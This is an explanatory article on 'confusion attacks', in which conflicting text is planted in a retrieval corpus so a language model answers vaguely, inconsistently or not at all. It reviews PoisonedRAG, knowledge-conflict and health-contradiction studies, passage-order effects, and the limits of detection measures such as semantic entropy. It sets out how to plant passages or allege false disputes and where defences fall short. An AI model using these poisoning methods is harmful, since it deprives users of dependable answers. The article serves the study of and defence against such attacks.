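# Confusion attacks on language models: planting conflicting text to produce vague or contradictory answers

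## What a confusion attack is

A confusion attack is an attempt to spoil a language model's answers by planting conflicting text where the model will read it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often search a collection of documents before they reply, so anyone who can add documents to that collection can influence the reply. A confusion attacker tries to make the model give a reply too vague to act on, refuse to answer, or give different answers when asked the same question again, whereas most attackers in the research literature try to push one false answer.

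"Confusion attack" is not an established term. Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately, in work on security and in work on how models handle conflicting sources.

### How a RAG system answers a question

Language models usually look things up through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a collection of texts (the corpus), a retriever that searches it, and a language model that writes the answer. Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work roughly this way. The corpus can be very large. One that researchers often use in experiments holds about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, and another holds 8.8 million from the web.

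The retriever converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embedding of every passage in the corpus. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings. The score of a passage T for a question Q is Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce the embeddings and Sim measures how close the embeddings are. The model receives a prompt containing the k highest-scoring passages, the question and some standing instructions. Zou and colleagues set k to five, so the model writes its answer from five passages.

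The score measures relevance, not truth, so a false passage on the right subject can rank as high as a true one. The model reads only five passages out of millions, so an attacker who gets two or three planted passages into the top five controls much of what the model reads, however small a share of the corpus they make up.

The model's standing instructions also matter. An appendix to the earlier version of the same work, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), gives the instructions used in its experiments, which tell the model to answer briefly from the passages and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. These instructions permit a refusal, so an attacker who wants one doesn't have to make the model break them.

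### Who can add text, and what they can see

Anyone who edits Wikipedia can plant text in a corpus built from it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attacker can target a corpus gathered from the web by publishing a website or a fake news story, and an employee can plant text in a company's private collection. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also counts data suppliers as possible attackers, since many operators merge third-party material or public feeds into their corpus and cannot check every document.

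Researchers disagree more about what the attacker can see. The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* cannot read the corpus or query the model. In the harder "black-box" setting, the attacker cannot see the retriever either. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when the operator uses a published one. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the attacker can query the finished system and read its replies, and so can revise a document until it works. Their attacker cannot look inside the model and may plant only one document per question.

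An attacker who cannot read the corpus doesn't know how many honest passages will appear alongside the planted ones. This is probably a bigger problem for an attacker who wants one particular answer than for one who only wants disagreement, because each honest passage already supplies one side of the disagreement.

### One false answer: PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* is the standard example of a single-answer attack. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then writes passages that meet two conditions. The retriever must rank each passage among the top k (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the false answer when it reads that passage alone (the generation condition). The two conditions can conflict. For example, a passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but would not lead the model to give the false answer.

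Zou and colleagues get around this by building each passage from two pieces. One piece carries the false claim. A language model writes it, and the attacker tests it and asks for new drafts until one works, which takes between one and three attempts on average. The other piece is meant to make the retriever rank the passage highly. In the black-box setting it is the question itself, and in the white-box setting the attacker tunes its wording against the retriever.

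The test used 100 questions with definite answers from each of three question sets, with five planted passages per question. In the black-box setting, Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of questions on which the attack reached its goal. PaLM 2, GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

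For confusion attacks the more interesting result is what happened when planted and honest passages were mixed. The 2024 appendix gives the success rate by the number of planted passages among the five that the model read:

| Question set (black-box setting) | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
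| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

So one planted passage among four others succeeded about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which presents a rival attack, claims that *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. The result seems to conflict with that claim, but the two may be compatible, because the four unplanted passages may not all contain the right answer. Some will be on the right topic without addressing the question. Success would then depend on the balance among the passages that offer an answer, and an attacker may need fewer planted passages than the total suggests.

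The table does not show what the model did when the attack failed. In the Natural Questions row, one planted passage failed to produce the false answer in 52% of cases. Those replies could have been correct answers, refusals, or hedges, and an attacker who wanted confusion would have counted the refusals and hedges as successes.

Zou and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that gave both the true answer and the false one would have counted. They compared this rule with human judgement and found similar success rates (for example, 97% by the rule and 92% by human judgement for GPT-4 in the black-box setting). But they made this comparison in the default condition, where nearly all of the five passages were planted and the model saw little conflicting text.

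### Aiming at usefulness instead of correctness

A confusion attack succeeds when a user asks a question the system could have answered and gets no dependable answer. It differs from a single-answer attack, in which the attacker chooses a specific answer and succeeds when the system gives it, leaving the user believing something false.

Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between attacks on a system's reliability and attacks on its availability, which in computer security means whether a service is there when people need it. They divide availability attacks into two kinds. A "hard failure" is an open refusal, which users and operators notice. A "soft failure" is a fluent, on-topic reply that contains no usable answer. Users are likely to blame gaps in the corpus, so the operator may take a long time to suspect an attack.

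The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on RAG by whether the attacker targets accuracy, privacy or fairness. An attack that produces a worthless reply doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories if the reply contains no false statement, leaks no secret and shows no bias against anyone.

Whether an attack is a confusion attack depends on its aim, not on whether the planted text raises doubt. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack in which several planted passages support one false answer, and another raises problems with the evidence for the true one, for example that its scope is narrow or its origin uncertain. This is a single-answer attack because the passage raising doubt steers the reader back to the false answer.

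### Three kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) introduced the field's usual terms for disagreement, distinguishing three kinds by where the two conflicting claims come from.

Inter-context conflict is disagreement between passages that the model receives together. Confusion attacks on RAG systems rely mainly on this kind of conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes it to noise, outdated documents and deliberate misinformation, and the first two can occur without an attacker.

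Context-memory conflict occurs when a passage disagrees with what the model learned in training. A planted passage that misdates a famous battle by ten years creates this conflict even if no other passage mentions the date. On obscure questions, the model may have learned nothing in training, in which case it can draw only on the passages.

Intra-memory conflict is disagreement within what the model learned, and it shows when the model answers two wordings of the same question differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces it mainly to conflicting information in the training data. The paper also notes that extra text in the prompt gives some control over context-memory conflict, whereas intra-memory conflict arises without any such text. Removing a contradiction that a model has already learned is much harder than deleting a bad passage from a corpus, which an operator can do in a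 minute.

Passages can also conflict without any of them being false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides conflicts within the context into six types, one of which is misinformation. Others come from differences in time (both statements were true, in different years), granularity (one source names the city and another the country) or perspective, or from ambiguity. A careful reader can often resolve these conflicts, but the seven models tested on 5,781 examples had trouble. Some examples required several steps of reasoning to find the conflict.

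### Real disagreement and reported disagreement

An attacker can plant passages that give conflicting answers, so that the sources really do disagree. Alternatively, the attacker can plant a single passage with the false claim that the sources disagree, when the genuine passages agree.

The second method takes less effort and is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested, which was a single document that leads the model to cite conflicts or ambiguities that don't exist. A program that extracts the answer from each passage and compares them will detect a clash if the passages give rival answers. It will miss a passage that only alleges a dispute, because that passage contains no rival answer and the answers the program does extract will agree. Evidence that models are robust to one method is therefore only weak evidence that they are robust to the other.

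### Four ways for the answer to fail

As an invented example, suppose a user asks what year the lighthouse at Tarnholt first entered service. The true answer is 1887, and the retriever returns five passages. A harbour history and a travel guide both give 1887, while an engineering article describes the lamp but gives no date. The attacker planted the other two, a local-history page that gives 1894 and a heritage listing that gives 1879.

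One possible result is an **unstable** answer. Asked the same question ten times, the model might reply 1887 six times, 1894 three times and 1879 once. Or it might reply 1887 every time until the heritage listing is moved to the front of the passages, and 1879 after that. Replies vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random, and the models are also sensitive to the position of evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports a consistent preference for evidence that comes earlier. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites other work in which larger models favoured evidence that came later. The direction of the effect seems unsettled, but either preference is enough to make an answer depend on the order of the passages. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when only that order changes. Each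 reply looks clear and confident, so a person who asks once will notice nothing wrong.

For comparison, the attack in *PoisonedRAG* worked about as well when Zou and colleagues increased the randomness of the models' output. Almost all the passages supported the same falsehood, so random variation was unlikely to change the answer.

The model could also give a **vague answer**. It might write a paragraph on coastal shipping in the late nineteenth century and note that accounts of the lighthouse's early years vary, without ever naming a year. Everything in the paragraph could be true. This soft failure is hard to measure because a person or another model has to judge whether the reply answered the question.

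An **abstention**, a response that the year cannot be determined from the available material, is easier to spot. Software can count most abstentions by searching for stock phrases, and an operator who sees many of them on one topic has a reason to check the corpus.

Finally, the answer can be **self-contradictory**. The reply first dates the lighthouse to 1887, then two sentences later puts its centenary in 1994, which implies the attacker's year, 1894. A scoring rule that searches for the correct year would mark this reply as right, and one that searches for the attacker's year may also miss the contradiction because 1894 never appears in the reply.

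If the attacker had used the easier method, they would have planted one passage instead of two, saying that the lighthouse's date is disputed and giving no date of its own. The model then seems most likely to answer vaguely or abstain, because it has only one year to name. Its answers could still vary between runs, with 1887 in some and a hedge in others.

These four outcomes are different from a good answer to a bad set of sources. A reply handles the conflict well if it gives 1887, mentions that two pages have other dates, and explains why those pages look less trustworthy. Abstaining is sometimes right too, if the evidence without the planted text is inconclusive. Researchers can count an outcome as damage only if they know what the system answered before the text was planted, so Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that their clean system had answered with substance.

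### Other attacks that resemble it

Attackers can also plant contradictions to run up a model's computing costs. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting one document per question in which a stated rule about how many claims are true clashes with the evidence for those claims. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, kept trying to reconcile the two. Across five commercial models, the average amount of reasoning text grew by a factor of 5 to 25. Accuracy did not fall, so contradictory sources do not always produce confused answers. For GPT-5.1 on the HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, perhaps because the planted document also carried relevant facts.

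The closest thing to an official use of the term "confusion attack" involves images. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, November 2025) presents a way to make multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, describe an image incoherently or wrongly. The method alters the image's pixels step by step to raise the entropy of the model's next word. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the candidate words with their probabilities p. It is low when one word is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely.

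On the four open models used to design the images, the best setting raised entropy to about five times its normal level. On models not used in the design, entropy rose to at most 1.65 times normal. Some proprietary models, including GPT-5.1, described scenes that weren't there, but only when the distortion was clearly visible to people. Gemini 3.0 correctly reported noise. Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest that website owners might use such images to keep AI agents away.

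Some of the results resemble those of a confusion attack. Of the five failures the paper lists, one is a claimed inability to see the image, which is close to an abstention, and another is a description that gets the general subject right but includes nothing informative, which is close to a vague answer. A third is a confident description of objects that don't exist. In a text attack, a confident falsehood that never varied would indicate a single-answer attack instead. The larger difference is in the mechanism. The images contain no claims for a model to compare, and a person looking at one would see static. A planted passage about Tarnholt is ordinary readable prose, and a person who had only those five passages might also be unsure of the date.

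## Opposing health documents and the model's certainty

A language model's uncertainty is in one way easier to measure than a person's, because the model calculates a probability for every word it might write next. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used those probabilities to test what happens when a model reads two web pages that support opposite answers to a health question. Nobody had planted the pages, but they put the models in the same position that a confusion attacker would want them in.

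### The questions and the pages

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 items, each with a yes/no health question, the answer that scientific evidence supports, one web page that supports that answer and one that contradicts it. One question is whether coffee can help people lose weight. The questions and pages come from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, whose assessors had judged which answer each page supports. The pages come from the general web, are often informal, and average 2,347 words.

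The collection's 920 items use only 81 different questions, so each question appears with about eleven pairs of pages on average. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items.

Han and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one of them, Meditron3-8B, has had extra medical training. Each model answered every question under five conditions: no page, the correct page only, the incorrect page only, both pages with the correct one first, and both pages with the incorrect one first. The two prompts with both pages differ only in the order of the text, so only the order can explain a change in the answer between them.

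### How Han and colleagues measured certainty

The prompt told the model to answer only YES or NO. Before a model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit. Han and colleagues took the logits for YES and NO, ignored all other words, and converted the two scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(YES) = e^z(YES) / (e^z(YES) + e^z(NO))

One measure of certainty based on this probability is confidence, the larger of p(YES) and p(NO), which runs from 0.5 to 1. Another is binary entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the entropy formula from the previous section with only two options. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, it is 0.693 when the options are equally likely, 0.325 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 when the model is certain.

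The logit margin is the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability minus the logarithm of the other answer's. It is 0 for an even split, about 2.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. Because the margin has no upper limit, it can still change substantially when confidence is close to 1 and barely changes.

A model can be confident and wrong, so Han and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins given more weight. For example, if a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of about 0.95 and gets 70 right, that bin has a gap of 0.25. They also calculated a ranking score, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher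 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The averages over the six models were:

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.754 |
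| Both, incorrect first | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.654 |

A correct page raised accuracy by about nine points, but adding an incorrect page after it returned accuracy to the level the models reached with no pages. When the incorrect page came first, accuracy fell another eleven points. Answering "no" to everything would get 73.5% of these items right, slightly more than the average model did with the pages in that order.

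### The same pages in a different order

When the two pages swapped places, the flip rate ran from 11.4% to 25.2%:

| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
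| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

All six models did better with the correct page first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be chance. Han and colleagues describe that model as close to treating the two orders alike. Its accuracy gap of 2.1 points supports this, but its flip rate was 11.4%. Because there are only two possible answers, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Moving the incorrect page to the front therefore spoiled roughly 7% of the answers and corrected roughly 5%. These changes nearly cancel in the accuracy figure, but both serve an attacker who wants unstable answers.

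For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, almost every flip went from right to wrong when the incorrect page moved to the front.

The preference for the first page is less general than the results for these six models suggest. In the earlier tests by Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second, a gap of 13.4 points, compared with an average of 11.1 for the six small models. But a one-billion-parameter model with biomedical training did about six points better when the correct page came last. Meditron3-8B showed no order effect in their tests (79.6% and 79.8%), but it lost seven points on the same pages in the later study. Small differences in how the two teams formatted their prompts may explain this. An attacker could probably expect the order to make some difference, but could not be sure which position is stronger.

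### Confidence falls much less than accuracy

A model that detects a conflict between its sources should become less confident. Mean confidence fell only slightly, however, when an incorrect page was added to a correct one. With the correct page first, confidence fell by 0.048 and accuracy by about 9 points. With the incorrect page first, confidence fell by 0.060 and accuracy by about 20 points.

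In one extreme case, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered YES when the correct page came first and NO when the incorrect page came first, and its confidence rounded to 1.000 both times. Anyone who asked only once would have received a firm answer, with no sign that it depended on the order of the pages.

The two pages in that example hardly contradict each other. One recommends exercise because it raises protective cholesterol and lower triglycerides, another blood fat. The other says exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly, but recommends it for the heart and circulation. A doctor could accept most of both, but the yes/no format didn't let the model do so, and its answer depended on the order of the pages instead.

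Not every model was this overconfident. With the incorrect page first, the calibration error was only 0.022 for Meditron3-8B and 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the other four models had errors between 0.21 and 0.26. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between Llama-3.1-8B, which gave answers with a probability close to 1 whatever text it was given, and Meditron3-8B, whose probabilities spread out when the pages conflicted. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since these two models have the same number of parameters.

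### Why a second, opposing page can make a model more certain

Adding a conflicting document can make a model more certain. Han and colleagues compared a prompt that held only an incorrect page with one that added a correct page in front of it. Four of the six models became more certain when the correct page was added. The average logit margin rose by 1.15, but mean confidence rose by less than 0.01, partly because it was already high.

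Han and colleagues conclude that a model's certainty depends more on which page dominates the answer than on whether the pages contradict each other. The correct page might dominate because it usually agrees with what the models learned in training. The models answered 82% of the questions correctly with no page at all, so even a single incorrect page usually conflicts with their memory. Adding a correct page puts two sources, that page and the model's memory, against one.

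Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that training contributes +2 towards YES on the logit scale, a page for YES contributes +3 and a page for NO contributes −3, and suppose that contributions simply add up:

- With only the NO page, the total is −1. The model answers NO with a confidence of 0.73.
- With both pages, the total is +2. The model answers YES with a confidence of 0.88.
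- With only the YES page, the total is +5. The model answers YES with a confidence of 0.99.

Confidence rises when the YES page is added to the NO page and falls when the NO page is added to the YES page, although the final prompt is the same. The sum ignores the order of the pages, but order affects real models. When the correct page came after the incorrect one instead of before it, the margins of some models rose and those of others fell.

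Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*, give a more general account of the same idea for conflicts between a retrieved text and the model's training. They define uncertainty as the entropy of the output given the question and the retrieved text. They argue that it depends on the difference between how strongly the text conflicts with what the model learned and how much new information the text supplies. The model follows the text when this difference is very low and keeps to its training when it is very high. Uncertainty is low in both cases and peaks at a boundary in between, where neither source dominates.

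The derivation is loose. One step treats a probability as proportional to that difference, which, unlike a probability, can be negative. Wang and colleagues also ran their experiments on Llama2-7B and Qwen-7B, which are old and small. Their account is better treated as a rough description than as a law, but it fits the health results well.

Before a confusion attack, the honest passages in a corpus agree with each other and usually with the model's training. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered confidence in all six models, so an attacker who plants opposing text in such a corpus can expect to add some doubt. Creating a lot of doubt would require the two sides to be closely balanced. The point of balance differs between questions and models, and an attacker who cannot see the corpus or the model's probabilities would have trouble finding it.

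### Entropy that rises on one topic and falls on another

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, found changes in both directions on a different task. They asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some claims were plainly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break up human DNA. Others exaggerated a real effect, and some were reasonable but worded as absolutes.

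Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own position. Qi and Lerman presented the claim to the model as new information and asked for its opinion again. They varied the supposed source in four steps, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supposed evidence in four steps, from a pilot study with 24 people to a replicated trial with 8,200. The prompt also repeated the model's earlier answer and reasoning, so the new passage conflicted with the model's own stated view rather than with another document.

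They could measure entropy in two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. They normalized it so that 0 means all the probability is on one point of the seven-point scale and 1 means the probability is spread evenly over all seven.

In Qwen, contradiction mostly lowered entropy. It fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on whether blue-light glasses relieve eye strain, and from 0.65 to 0.43 on whether ice baths after training hold back muscle growth. In Llama, entropy rose from near zero to between 0.18 and 0.34 on genetically modified food, the ketogenic diet and ice baths, but fell from 0.56 to 0.33 on stretching before exercise. Contradicting the ice-bath claim therefore made Qwen more certain and Llama less certain, though each model was responding to a counter-claim it had generated itself.

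In these examples, entropy rose where the model was initially certain and fell where it was initially uncertain. Part of this is unavoidable, because an entropy near zero can only rise. Even so, a planted contradiction may help a confusion attacker least on questions where the model was already uncertain.

Qi and Lerman report that entropy had a floor of about 0.35 in both models, even when a model was fully committed to one answer. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero starting values they give for Llama. The exact levels therefore deserve some caution, and the direction of the changes may be more reliable than their size.

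Changes in the models' answers were also only weakly correlated with changes in entropy. Qi and Lerman measured persuasion by trust elasticity, the number of points a model moved towards the counter-claim divided by the product of the source level and the evidence level (each from 1 to 4). The correlation between the size of this score and the size of the entropy change was 0.19 for Llama, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and 0.12 for Qwen, which was not statistically significant. The weak correlation may partly reflect how the score is calculated, since a one-point move counts sixteen times as much with the weakest source and evidence as with the strongest. Either way, an operator watching entropy alone would miss many of the cases in which a contradicting passage had changed a model's answer.

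### A score for deciding when not to answer

If confidence is a poor warning, a system might do better by looking for conflict directly. Han and colleagues built a conflict-aware abstention score to test this. A small classifier estimates the risk r that an answer is wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. It uses the model's confidence, entropy and margin, together with embeddings of the question and the pages. The score then combines this risk with the confidence c:

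score = (1 − α)c − αr

With α set to 0.5, confidence and risk have equal weight. An answer with a confidence of 0.98 and a risk of 0.6 scores 0.19, while an answer with a confidence of 0.85 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.375, so the system ranks the less confident answer higher. It ranks all its answers this way, gives those with the highest scores and abstains on the rest.

The test covered the two hardest conditions, with targets of answering 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions. When the model was given both pages with the incorrect one first, selecting answers by the score gave accuracy 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points higher on the questions answered than selecting by confidence alone. At the 25% target, accuracy was 94.1% with the score and 79.7% with confidence alone. When the model was given only an incorrect page, the gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points. In that condition, keeping only the most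 confident answers gave slightly lower accuracy than answering every question.

The averages somewhat overstate the conflict-aware score's advantage over the confidence ranking, because the two methods did not always answer the same number of questions, and accuracy should be higher when a method answers fewer. Qwen3-4B had so many answers tied at the top of the confidence scale that the confidence ranking couldn't separate them. At the 25% target with only an incorrect page, the confidence ranking answered 78% of the questions, compared with 26% for the conflict-aware score.

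This doesn't explain all of the gain, though. When the incorrect page came first, Meditron3-8B answered about 23% of the questions under both methods, but its accuracy was 97.6% with the score and 79.1% without it.

The repeated questions are a more serious worry. Han and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%, but they do not say whether they kept each question's items on one side of the split. The 920 items come from 81 questions, so if a question's items fell on both sides, the classifier may have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong instead of what a conflict looks like. They also trained a separate classifier for each condition, with the correct answers available. A working system would have no label showing whether the two pages were both genuine, both planted or one of each.

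They also tried a version that needed less information, training the classifier to predict a large fall in confidence compared with the prompt that held only the correct page. It identified wrong answers less well than raw confidence did. This fits the rest of the evidence, in which a loss of confidence and a wrong answer often don't occur together.

Abstaining also has a drawback specific to confusion attacks, because a withheld answer is one of the results the attacker wants, and this system withholds three quarters of its answers. The score protects users from confident errors, but it doesn't get them the answer they would have had from a clean corpus.

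### Documents written to mislead

The incorrect pages in these tests were ordinary web pages that happened to be wrong, but an attacker can write something more persuasive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of text on 49 health questions, also from TREC. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, were given one document at a time. The documents were helpful web pages, harmful web pages, or adversarial texts that a language model had produced by six methods. All the adversarial texts supported a false answer, so this was a test of single-answer attacks.

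On 27 neutrally worded questions about general health, GPT-5 answered correctly 81.6% of the time with no document and 98.7% of the time with a helpful one. Its accuracy fell to 43.4% with harmful web pages and to 2.6% with the most effective adversarial texts, which a language model wrote from scratch given only the question and the false answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 4.4% with the same texts.

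The models did better on questions about COVID-19, where GPT-5 still took the correct side in 31.1% of cases with those texts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models more heavily against misinformation on that subject.

A confusion attack, however, leaves correct text in place beside the planted text. Amirshahi and colleagues report, based on GPT-4.1, that models can stay robust when helpful evidence is also available. Similarly, in the health results above, adding a correct page to an incorrect one raised mean accuracy from 0.425 to between 0.714 and 0.825. These results suggest that a planted page has much less effect when the model can also read a correct one, but they don't show that the resulting answers are stable or clear.

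Han and colleagues tested only small models, a limitation that results from larger ones partly address. GPT-4o had a clear order effect, and GPT-5 nearly always followed the most effective adversarial texts on general health questions. But none of these studies measured flip rates or calibration in a current frontier model. Han and colleagues also switched off written reasoning in two Qwen models because they needed the first word of the output to be the answer. A model that reasons first might detect the disagreement and respond differently.

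### What a forced yes or no leaves out

The larger limitation is that the experiment gives good evidence on unstable answers but almost none on vague ones, because the model can only reply YES or NO and cannot hedge or abstain. Without this restriction, a model might begin its reply with YES 6% of the time, with NO 2% of the time, and with a hedge such as "it depends" the other 92% of the time. Han and colleagues' calculation discards the 92% and rescales the rest, so the model appears to answer YES with a confidence of 0.75 even though it would usually have hedged.

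Amirshahi and colleagues let their models write full replies and used a second model to judge which side each reply took. But they counted only whether that side was correct, so a reply that took no side would count as a failure, just like one that took the wrong side.

### Semantic entropy

Measuring certainty in free text needs a different method, since a model can express one answer in many ways. "It entered service in 1887" and "1887" are different strings of words with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by calculating entropy over meanings instead of words. The calculation has four steps:

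1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this step uses natural-language inference, software that judges whether one statement follows from another.
3. Work out the probability of each group. In the version that Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out, each answer is weighted by how likely the model was to produce it. If all answers get equal weight, the probability of a group is just its share of the answers.
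4. Calculate H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), where C stands for each group in turn.

With ten sampled answers of equal weight, a 5/5 split between "yes" and "no" gives −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or 0.693 nats. A 9/1 split gives −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325. These match the values of binary entropy given earlier, because for a two-way question repeated sampling is a slower way of estimating the probability that Han and colleagues read directly from the model. The method also works with more than two answers, and with questions for which the model has no documents and draws only on its training. Some other cases, including the invented lighthouse from the previous section:

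| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Six "1887", three "1894", one "1879" | 0.898 |
| Five "1887", five "the date is disputed" | 0.693 |
| Ten "the date is disputed" | 0 |
| Ten "1887" | 0 |
| Ten "1894" (false) | 0 |

Semantic entropy is therefore good at detecting answers that change from one run to the next. But it gives the lowest possible value to a model that always replies that the date is disputed, which is the result a confusion attacker would most want. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A hedge that appears every time isn't arbitrary, so it falls outside what the measure was meant to detect.

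Semantic entropy can also miss instability that comes from the order of the passages. In the cholesterol example, ten samples with the correct page first would almost certainly all be YES, and ten with the incorrect page first would all be NO, so semantic entropy would be 0 in both cases. It would reach 0.693 only if the samples were pooled across both orders, with five answers from each. A test for confusion attacks that uses this measure should therefore shuffle the passages as well as repeat the question.

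Ma and colleagues criticize the result in the final row of the table, where a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, just like a model that is always right. They report that in some datasets the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all sampled answers agreed. Their alternative, semantic energy, keeps the grouping step but uses the raw logits, because converting logits into probabilities removes information about how strongly the model supports any answer at all.

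When all the answers to a question fell into one group, semantic entropy was always 0, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic energy did modestly better, giving a right answer a better score than a wrong one between 59% and 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. It would probably do little to detect vague answers, because a model can produce "the date is disputed" with as much confidence as a specific year. Detecting unjustified vagueness requires reading what the reply claims and checking whether the sources support its hedging.

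## Whether answers admit that sources disagree

A model that reads two conflicting documents can answer from one with no hint of the conflict, report the conflict and still answer, or report it and leave the question open. The probabilities discussed in the previous section can't separate these cases, because a model can assign equally high probabilities to its words in all three. Two studies from 2026 looked at the wording of the replies instead. Neither involved an attacker, but both used some documents that contained deliberate falsehoods.

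### Two documents with incompatible answers

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) used 1,500 questions from FaithEval, a benchmark that tests whether models answer faithfully from the documents they receive. Each question comes with two documents, one with the original answer and one with a misleading one. In one pair, Ireland gains independence in 1922 in the first document and 1985 in the second.

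The two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, are tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters each. Assefa and Cho chose small models partly because they are less likely to have learned the answers in training. Without any documents, Qwen produced neither candidate answer for 1,131 of the 1,386 questions they checked.

A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sorted the replies by whether they silently picked one answer, reported the clash but favored one answer, or reported it and left it open. It labeled poor, evasive or unclear replies "weak" and used a separate label for replies that broke off early. For Qwen's ordinary prompt, it also had a label for replies that mentioned the other answer without reporting a clash.

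| Judge's label | Qwen, ordinary prompt | Qwen, told to report conflict | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a side silently | 70.2% | 47.1% | 76.6% |
| Reports the clash but leans one way | 10.3% | 12.9% | 4.9% |
| Reports the clash and leaves it open | 0.6% | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| Mentions the other answer only | 15.5% | not used | not used |
| Weak | not used | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Cut off | 3.5% | 12.1% | 0.2% |

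Gemma's replies appear to come from the same instruction to report conflict, which it mostly ignored.

The instruction made Qwen report far more clashes, but nearly all of the increase came from replies that left the question open. Leaving these questions open is often right, since a model with one document on each side and no knowledge of its own has little basis for choosing. A system with four genuine passages and one planted passage would have a much better basis, so an open answer would usually be less useful to the user.

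The "weak" label is the closest of these to a vague answer, but it mixes evasive replies with bad ones, so Gemma's 13.5% is a poor measure of evasion. Assefa and Cho checked samples by hand and found the judge's labels noisy at the boundary between silent and leaning replies. They did not formally compare the judge with independent human raters.

### What steering changed

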